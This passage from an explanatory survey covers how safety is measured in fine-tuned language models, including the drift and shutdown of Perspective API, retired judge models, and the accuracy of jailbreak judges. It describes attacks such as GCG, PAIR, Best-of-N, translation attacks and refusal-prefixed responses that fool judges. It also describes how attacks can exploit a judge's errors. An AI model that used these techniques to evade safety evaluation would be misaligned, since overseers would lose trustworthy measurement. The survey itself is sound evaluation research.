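A year after the first study, a team with several of the same members questioned whether fine-tuning reliably lowers safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that earlier experiments used more or less arbitrary training settings, whereas a real user would choose the settings that perform best on the task. They therefore fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, tried four combinations of settings over five epochs, and picked the most accurate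 of the resulting 20 checkpoints. The table shows the share of responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta, classified as harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K (worked maths problems) | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k (reasoned science answers) | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
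| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| ARC (a single letter) | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |

The rate rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and fell in five. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, especially since each figure describes only one checkpoint. The large drops for Qwen 4B are harder to attribute to chance. Its original rate was high, and training on mathematics cut it by more than two thirds.

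Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer also depends on the benchmark. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B had a much lower harm rate than the original model on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on a set of clearly malicious prompts from the BeaverTails benchmark. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others.

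Changing the judge can also reverse a trend. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 1B on Alpaca, the harm rate measured by Llama Guard fell between the first and last epochs, but the compliance rate measured by the SORRY-Bench judge rose. The two measures can differ because a model can comply without producing anything dangerous. In one of Fraser and colleagues' examples, a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. The fine-tuned Llama replied with a harmless remark about the economy, while the fine-tuned Mistral wrote a list of obscene insults. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both requests as fulfilled.

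The difference in judges may partly explain why the two studies disagree about longer training. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance and found that it rose or stayed high with more epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard and found that safety usually recovered after the first two epochs. They also used a learning rate ten times higher than Fraser and colleagues did, so the judge can't be the whole explanation.

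An average over many kinds of harm can also hide changes. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports that three medical models and their three general-purpose counterparts all had average risk scores between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, but each medical model showed less of at least one specific risk, such as advice on doses. When asked about a treatment for a vaginal infection, the general-purpose Mistral hedged and recommended an examination, while its medical counterpart, BioMistral, made a confident claim about a different disease. By contrast, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, found a clear overall decline, from 5.60 for Qwen3-8B to 4.50 for a medical model built from it, where higher is safer.

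### Answers that make no sense

The highest rates in the table, 48.7% and 35.8%, are probably poor measures of harm. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, and training on it taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter. They often answered the safety test's requests for help with a crime the same way, and Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe. After training on BoolQ, Llama 8B answered "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard classified that as unsafe too.

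A short, meaningless answer, such as a single letter, can count as safe or unsafe depending on the rule. A judge that checks for useful harmful content should mark it safe, because it doesn't help the user. A program that checks for refusal phrases would find none and count the attack as a success. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard fails because its training data contained few such exchanges. Its input also includes the request, so when the reply is a single letter, nearly all the text it has to judge is the harmful request. Some short answers do have meaning, though. For example, "FALSE" would be an offensive reply to one prompt about whether women are smart enough for high-level jobs.

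Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, in this case the older model GPT-2. If GPT-2 assigns the successive tokens of a response the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Stray letters and garbled text are less predictable than ordinary sentences, so their perplexity is higher. Among the Qwen 4B checkpoints, Llama Guard's harm rate rose with perplexity, which suggests that the classifier was labeling responses as harmful when the models had only become less capable.

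Perplexity is only a warning sign, because a fluent answer to the wrong question can have low perplexity, and so can a sentence repeated over and over. A tester still needs to read some of the responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the new task, for example as multiple-choice questions, which would show how the model behaves in the format its users will see.

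Incoherent answers can also make a safety fix look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weights after fine-tuning to preserve safety training, cut the harm rate of the ARC-trained Qwen 4B from 48.7% to 4.5%. It also made the answers more coherent, so some of that drop may have come from Llama Guard classifying them more accurately.

### Measuring drift with known amounts of harmful data

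A test that finds no change after fine-tuning is informative only if it could have detected one. Jerry Kaplan addresses this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by checking a behavioural test much as a laboratory checks a scale. He uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or turning down power it doesn't need.

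The main set of questions tests this last tendency, which Kaplan calls self-interest. It has 30 questions in six phrasings each, and a separate model classifies the replies. Kaplan had every model answer everything twice. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 models and settings, the difference averaged 0.6 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

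He used the noise to calculate the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection), so halving it requires four times as many questions. For self-interest it was about 3 points in the best case and 11 in the worst. For a set of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench it was 11 to 23 points, so a small safety benchmark can miss a serious decline.

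Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to create drift of a known strength. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, a feature that users can switch off and that Llama 3.1 8B lacks. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers on self-interest changed, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

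| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights showed clear drift at 50%. Qwen's internal activity also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, which supports the view that the model had changed and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers. At 75% harmful data, a few sentences of reasoning, limited to 256 tokens, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5.

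The cause is uncertain. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without it. Reasoning might also give the original safety training more influence over the answer. Most of the fine-tunes were trained only once, and both models are small, so the 90% threshold may not hold elsewhere. Whatever the exact threshold, there is a practical risk because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and a score measured with reasoning on is weak evidence of how safe the model is in those settings.

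Kaplan's comparison model is itself fine-tuned, so the comparison isolates the effect of the harmful answers but leaves out the effect of fine-tuning itself. Training on correct advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests, relative to the original models, by 19 points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan did not plan these comparisons in advance, but their results are consistent with the earlier ones on harmless data.

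### Designing a before-and-after test

A company that wants to know whether its fine-tuned copy of a model is as safe as the original should test both. To find out whether a particular batch of data made the copy less safe, it also needs to test a copy trained without that batch, at the same size and settings.

The number of training runs needed also depends on the claim. A researcher who says one method is safer than another needs several runs of each and should report how much the scores vary between runs. A company that will deploy a single checkpoint can test that checkpoint repeatedly, but it can't assume the score will hold if it trains again on the same data. In both cases, the tester should use the temperature, languages and reasoning settings that users will have, and report how large a change the test could have missed.

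Several benchmarks are better than one, and the tester should report each score separately because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. A capability check should cover accuracy on the new task and whether the answers to the safety prompts are coherent.

Nikkumbh and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning can change how often a judge errs, which would contradict Kaplan's argument that a fixed judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. On Korean answers to harmless prompts, their classifier's flag rate was 5.5 percentage points higher for the fine-tuned model than for the original. Three native speakers, who didn't know which model had written each answer, also found an increase in harmful answers, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier indicated. A fourth reader, one of the researchers, found no increase. Adding harmless prompts to the test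 and having people grade a sample of answers from both models can show how much of a change in the score comes from the judge.

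## What happens to old results when the scoring classifier is retrained or withdrawn?

A before-and-after test needs the same classifier both times. Many researchers have relied on classifiers that someone else owns and can retrain or shut down. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free online service that rates how toxic text is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017, and publishers used it to moderate comments before researchers adopted it to grade language models. Its scores have shifted without any announcement that would explain the change, and the service closes on December 31, 2026.

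### How Perspective came to grade language models

Perspective scores a short text from 0 to 1 on toxicity and on related attributes such as insults and threats. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark around these scores. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used Perspective to select 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for the tested model to continue. Perspective scores the prompt and the continuation separately, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic.

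The benchmark's main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. For GPT-2, it was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford whose tests included these prompts. HELM generates five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and its main toxicity measure, the toxic fraction, is the share of continuations that Perspective scores as toxic. Even with an unchanged classifier, its results aren't comparable with those from the original procedure. If a model writes the same toxic sentence five times, HELM counts it once but still divides by five, so the toxic fraction for that prompt is 20%.

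Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. On that basis, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity only where half of all texts are toxic, and a chance of about 32% where 5% are. The cutoff of 0.5 is a convention, and a count of "toxic" texts depends on how many scores fall on each side of it.

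### The same text, scored again

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts texts, whose wording had not changed since 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
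| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the original second halves | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. (The study gives the fall as 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.) But 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, so Jigsaw hadn't simply shifted every score downwards. The classifier's ranking of texts by toxicity had also changed, which meant researchers couldn't compensate just by lowering the cutoff.

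Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a prompt that begins a definition of arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest rises were mostly for prompts with unusual compound swearwords, which the earlier version had apparently missed. One of these prompts, which says only that some people "have made assloads of animated shorts", rose from 0.14 to 0.60, although it insults nobody. These examples are the most extreme changes, and Pozzobon and colleagues did not have people label a random sample, so we can't tell from the study how often the newer scores were right.

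In April 2023 they also rescored the saved responses of all 37 models then on HELM. The leaderboard had scored each model once, when it was added, and kept that score. On the toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. The largest change was for OpenAI's text-curie-001, whose toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, moving it from 35th place to 23rd (first place is the least toxic).

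A fall of 1.7 percentage points moved the model twelve places because the models in that part of the table had nearly equal scores. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% and still dropped three places. Many of the 24 changes were therefore swaps between models whose scores barely differed. The top of the table was stable and consisted mostly of models from Cohere, the researchers' employer. Still, after HELM had been running for only about six months, a reader comparing text-curie-001 with its neighbours would have been comparing scores from different versions of the classifier.

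The effect was larger for UDDIA, a method published in late 2022 for making a model's output less toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its saved output a few months later, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. The change in the classifier lowered UDDIA's score by 9.6 points, whereas three of the five methods Gehman and colleagues had tested for reducing GPT-2's toxicity lowered the same measure by only two to five points on non-toxic prompts.

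Researchers often test only their new method and copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. If the classifier has become more lenient in the meantime, the new method appears better than it is. UDDIA's comparison used baseline scores copied in this way. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had on publication.

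Another method, DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining), looked less toxic relative to the others after rescoring. DAPT trains a model further on text that Perspective has rated as non-toxic. Its better relative score under a later version of Perspective is some evidence that it does more than fit the quirks of one version, although the two versions may share many of the same errors.

### Old prompt labels with new response scores

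A researcher who knows that Perspective has changed may rescore the responses but keep the published labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as standard practice but consider it incorrect, because the two sets of scores come from conflicting versions of Perspective. The figures for text-curie-001 show the effect.

| Prompt labels | Response scores | Toxic fraction, toxic prompts | Toxic fraction, non-toxic prompts |
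|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Published | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Published | Rescored | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Rescored | Rescored | 12.8% | 2.1% |

Updating the prompt labels raises the toxic fraction in both groups, although the responses and their scores are the same in the second and third rows. This happens because prompts move between the groups. Suppose a test has 250 prompts with one response each. The old labels put 100 prompts in the toxic group. The newer classifier labels 50 of those toxic, and 14% of the responses to them are toxic. It labels the other 50 non-toxic, and 4% of the responses to them are toxic. The remaining 150 prompts are non-toxic under both sets of labels, and 2% of the responses to them are toxic.

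With the old labels, the toxic group has a rate of 9% and the non-toxic group 2%. With the new labels, the 50 milder prompts move to the non-toxic group. The toxic group's rate rises to 14% because it has lost its mildest prompts. The non-toxic group's rate rises to 2.5% because the prompts it gains lead to toxic responses more often than those it already had. The total is 12 toxic responses in both cases.

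Mixed scoring therefore makes models look less toxic than consistent scoring with the newer version would. For text-curie-001, the score falls 1.7 points from the published figure with mixed scoring but rises 2.1 points with consistent scoring. That rise doesn't mean the model was more toxic than HELM reported, because the toxic group now contains fewer and harsher prompts. The consistent scores can be compared across models, but not with the scores published earlier.

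The widely cited HELM rank changes combine rescored responses with the published prompt labels. Pozzobon and colleagues also report fully rescored figures, which would put text-curie-001 27th or 28th, not 23rd. The ranking still depended on the date of scoring, but part of the twelve-place jump comes from combining old labels with new scores.

### A better classifier can still break the series

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) compared the existing service with a new multilingual classifier using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On comments from the service's real traffic that mixed two or more languages, AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. On English comments, it rose only from 0.974 to 0.977.

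Old and new scores may not be interchangeable even when AUC is nearly constant, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score, AUC would stay the same, but no text could score above 0.5, so every model would have a toxic fraction of zero. A developer can therefore correctly report that a new version is at least as accurate as the old one, even though every benchmark that uses a fixed cutoff gives different results.

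It is uncertain whether this classifier caused the changes that Pozzobon and colleagues found. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages only, and Lees and colleagues say the launch did not affect existing languages, including English. They planned to move those languages to the new classifier later.

The update also left doubts about Perspective's accuracy. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote a test of toxic language that earlier detectors had tended to miss, and found "troubling shortcomings" in Perspective in several categories. The newer scores may well be better on average, as the football club example suggests, but they are not accurate enough to be the standard for judging the older ones.

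Freezing the classifier in 2020 would have kept scores comparable, but it would also have preserved the classifier's mistakes about Indonesian football. The frozen classifier would have missed new slurs and coded language. Hartmann and colleagues accept that these justified updates, but they criticize Jigsaw for retraining Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting users request a particular version. Jigsaw told users that it could not announce every update.

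By contrast, Google Cloud warned people using its software for reading text in images, in its October 2021 *Service announcements*, that a new model would change the distribution of confidence scores, and gave them 90 days to test it. Such notice gives researchers time to score the same material with both versions and measure the difference, though it doesn't make old and new scores comparable.

Perspective was not necessarily worse than its competitors. Outsiders could find its faults more easily because Jigsaw published technical papers, training data and its own tests for bias. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable evidence exists about closed alternatives.

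### The shutdown and the archive

After December 31, 2026, no one outside Google will be able to rescore anything with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and isn't helping users move to another service.

Many results depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter training data, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 18 were critiques. Researchers were still using it in its final year. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study from May, used Perspective to grade the output of GPT-2 and of a detoxification method.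 The study saved every raw response from the service, so later readers can at least check its calculations.

Hartmann and colleagues also built an archive of Perspective scores. Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, they sent the service about 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets and obtained scores for 5,897,618 of them. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, the archive records an identifier, six scores (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat), the language and the time of the request. It omits the texts, so users have to download the original datasets and match the identifiers. Some texts from social media datasets may no longer be available.

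The archive preserves one set of Perspective scores for well-known texts. It holds 198,231 records from RealToxicityPrompts, about two for each sentence, so researchers can compare the scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026 to see whether the classifier kept changing. Hartmann and colleagues have not yet done this analysis. Developers of a new classifier can also run it on the same texts and report where its scores differ from Perspective's.

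But the archive can't be used to score new text. A researcher who tests a new model in 2027 will have responses that Perspective never scored, and no way to place them on the old scale. A classifier trained on the archived scores would only approximate Perspective, and nobody could check its errors on new kinds of text. Nor can anyone verify a 2021 score that came without its text, since neither the archive nor the live service can reproduce the version of the classifier that produced it. Even the archived scores might not all come from one version. Perspective doesn't report its version number, so the time of each request is the closest substitute.

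If Jigsaw released the classifier's weights, researchers could keep scoring new text on the old scale for as long as they found it useful. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to publish the model versions for each language and its instructions to the people who labelled the training data.

### Other judges that have been withdrawn

The benchmark TruthfulQA lost its original judges in early 2024. It has a multiple-choice form and an open-ended form. In the open-ended form, a model writes its own answers, and two fine-tuned judges assess whether the answers are true and informative. Both judges were versions of Curie, an OpenAI model that customers could use only through the company's servers. In 2023, OpenAI announced that customers could use models fine-tuned on its older systems only until January 4, 2024, and would then have to train replacements on newer ones.

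The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, trained new judges on Llama 2, whose weights are public. According to the model card for *truthfulqa info judge llama2 7B*, it did so because Curie was no longer available for the evaluation. Anyone can now keep an exact copy of the judge that its owner can't change or withdraw. This protects future scores but doesn't make them comparable with the old ones. If the Curie judges graded one model in 2022 and the Llama judges graded another in 2024, it is too late to run the Curie judges on the newer model's answers.

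OpenAI has also replaced its moderation classifier, which researchers use to judge harmful output. Its *Deprecations* page records that OpenAI shut down all its text-moderation models on October 27, 2025, six months after notifying developers, and recommended omni-moderation instead. OpenAI reports that an update to its moderation model improved accuracy across forty languages. As with Perspective, the replacement may be better, but researchers can no longer score new models with the old classifier to compare them with earlier attack success rates. Hartmann and colleagues add that the name "omni-moderation-latest" may refer to different models over time, so the classifier could again change without notice.

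General-purpose models used as judges are also retired eventually. OpenAI retired the first dated version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version for retirement in October. It says it will retire the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI announced the January retirements three months ahead, although on the same page it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models.

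With a dated version, unlike a service such as Perspective, a researcher can name the judge and knows when it will be withdrawn. Until then, the researcher can have it grade new responses alongside old ones. Afterward, the researcher can still compare the old scores with each other but can't add a new model to the series.

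## Does an unchanged judge stay accurate when the models and attacks change?

Keeping an exact copy of a judge protects a researcher from retraining and shutdowns like those at Perspective, but the judge can still become less accurate. Newer models write differently from the ones the judge's developer used to train and check it, and new attacks can distort responses in ways the developer never saw. The ASR can then change even though the judge and the true rate of harm have stayed the same.

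In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of distribution shift that can make a judge less accurate. Attack shift occurs when an attack produces responses unlike those used to validate the judge, such as garbled text. Model shift occurs when a judge validated on one model's responses grades those of a model with a different style. Data shift occurs when the subject of the requests changes. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

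### How new responses mislead a judge

Translation attacks are an extreme case of attack shift. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into four languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small open models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a grading method that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Of 50 final responses the researchers read from one of the models, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

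In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether judges stay accurate when the models they judge change, though on mathematics and general knowledge questions instead of safety. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from two written by the same model. On the mathematics questions, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Some of that drop could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored up to 7.6 percentage points higher on the same test, so outdated training data caused at least part of the drop.

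Style alone can mislead a safety judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that stylistic changes raised a judge's false negative rate by as much as 0.24, so it missed up to 24 more of every 100 harmful responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, changed harmful responses only by adding a one-sentence refusal at the start. Three small general-purpose models used as judges then reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed only 0.4%. A new model that habitually apologises before it complies could therefore look safer than its predecessor under some judges but not others.

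Data shift also affects judges of current models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a panel of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The panel missed 33% of the harmful responses about biology but only 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. At the panel's overall false positive rate of 2.3%, a model that gave harmful answers to 30% of the requests in each area would have a measured rate of about 22% for biology and 28% for cyberattacks.

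### The "Coin Flip" experiment

Schwinn and colleagues tested how judges perform when all three shifts occur together. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and tried five ways of getting harmful answers from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These included sending the plain request repeatedly, GCG, and PAIR, which uses a second model to keep rewriting the prompt.

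People graded 6,642 of the responses from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired outside labellers for the rest. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. The labels measure willingness to comply, so instructions for a crime could count as harmful even if they wouldn't work.

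Four judges then graded the responses: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. Schwinn and colleagues measured accuracy on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the study's text and 53% according to a figure caption. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time.

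Moving the cutoff would fix a judge that was only stricter or more lenient than the people, because it would still rank harmful responses above harmless ones. AUROC (the same measure as the AUC that Jigsaw reported for Perspective) measures this ranking, and 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cutoff would have made it accurate.

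The study's evidence on how the shifts interact is weaker. Schwinn and colleagues give an example of an interaction between attack and model: on plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. But the balanced set averages only about 137 responses for each pair of model and attack, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two pairs is about 12 points, nearly as large as the gap in this example.

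### How the choice of responses affects the result

Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They did this to save money, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, which is of little use for evaluating judges. This meant that one judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the sample, and similar judges are likely to make similar mistakes.

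A judge can therefore have near-chance accuracy on this sample and high accuracy overall. If 800 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that the judge always recognises, and it is right on half of the other 200, its overall accuracy is 90%. The phrase "no better than a coin flip" is true only of the difficult responses.

The study's description of its sample also contains an error. It lists 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the study also reports that the number of responses falls as the grade rises from 1 to 5. The three harmful grades therefore can't account for more than 60% of the responses. If the counts are right, then of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, people judged only about 22% harmful.

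Tests without this filter give much higher accuracy. Gao ran the same HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled responses and found it 90% accurate. That result may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because HarmBench's developers assembled those responses to validate it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used 400 responses from a different source and measured 88.3%. These responses came from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence of the classifier's accuracy on newer models.

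Mu's second dataset is a closer match to the difficult sample. It has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, with no refusals, and 22% of them are harmful. The best method, JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was 95.2% accurate. A recent Qwen model using StrongREJECT's written instructions reached 93.0%. These figures are less impressive than they look because calling every response harmless would have been 78% accurate. Another judge, from JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate even though more than a third of the responses it flagged were harmless. But JADES wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the harmless responses, so removing refusals doesn't reduce every judge to guessing.

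I think the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the study's title. Older judges do badly on responses that have already fooled a similar judge, but newer, better-designed judges can do well on many responses that aren't refusals. Running the newer judges on the "Coin Flip" sample would show how much of the problem is due to the judges and how much to the way the responses were selected, but no one has done this yet.

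### False alarms and the ranking of attacks

The difficult responses matter even if they are rare, because an attack often counts as successful after a single flagged response. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it would flag about ten in 10,000, so the attack could count as successful even if every response were harmless. Schwinn and colleagues call this implicit judge hacking, since the attack exploits the judge's mistakes without being designed to. GCG-REINFORCE, another of the five, uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, so it may find text that the judge wrongly flags instead of text that is more harmful.

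Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 plain requests 100 times each and found that the success rate depended heavily on the judge. The refusal-phrase program counted at least one success for every request, while the Qwen3 judge did so for 50% of them. One researcher's informal reading gave a figure of about 42%. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

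Schwinn and colleagues correct for false alarms by multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks before this correction and the lowest after it.

A judge can have low precision on an attack's outputs even if the attack hasn't made it less accurate, because precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. Based on Gao's figures, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses, and its precision was 83.5% on a set in which 45% of the responses were harmful. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 24% if only 5% were harmful. A judge will therefore have low precision on an attack that makes thousands of mostly unsuccessful attempts, even if its error rates don't change. Either way, a tester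 needs to measure precision separately for each attack and model, using human labels.

The correction also doesn't account for harmful responses that a judge misses. The table uses Gao's results to show what each of four judges would report on the same 596 responses, of which people considered 45.3% harmful. Recall, the true positive rate in the earlier formula for judge errors, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged.

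| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged | Share flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction works for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful responses. It makes the other three scores slightly less accurate, because they were already too low and it lowers them further. Dividing the last column by recall would give the true rate in each case, but the "Coin Flip" data can't provide recall for StrongREJECT because nobody labelled the responses it had passed as safe. The study can therefore show that StrongREJECT's scores are too high, but not that they are too low.

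### Panels and stronger judges

A panel of judges cancels out errors only if its members make different ones. Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging the four judges' scores produced no clear correlation with the human grades. They also defined a measure of agreement, the Judge Concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, then

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

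With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19, and an even split 0. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. The sample probably exaggerates this problem because it includes only harmless responses that StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated as harmful.

Newer and larger judges can still disagree sharply. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gave 6,840 attempted attacks to five judges from different companies. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful and three other judges labeled between 58.3% and 66.0% harmful, but Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20.0% harmful. The study counted an attack as successful if at least four of the five judges agreed, so when Gemini labeled a response harmless, all four of the others had to label it harmful. Replacing Gemini with a judge that labels more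 responses harmful could raise the ASR considerably with no change in the responses. The agreement among the other four doesn't show that Gemini was wrong, since they may share a mistake.

The three-evaluator panel in *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with human labels on 89.0% of the 600 responses. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless responses but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, a different pattern from the "Coin Flip" results. The panel's scores for these current models are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and multiplying them by precision would make them less accurate.

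Other recent audits found that judges' errors were mostly false alarms. Chang and colleagues found that the judge in their study of small models labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, audited equal numbers of attacks that its judges had labelled successes and failures. The judge used to build the dataset matched human labels 94% of the time, and the one used for the final scores matched them 98% of the time. Every error was a false success, so about 12% of the first judge's claimed successes and 4% of the second's were wrong. These judges had an easier task than most, because each attack had a specific target and the agent's record showed whether the attack had reached it.

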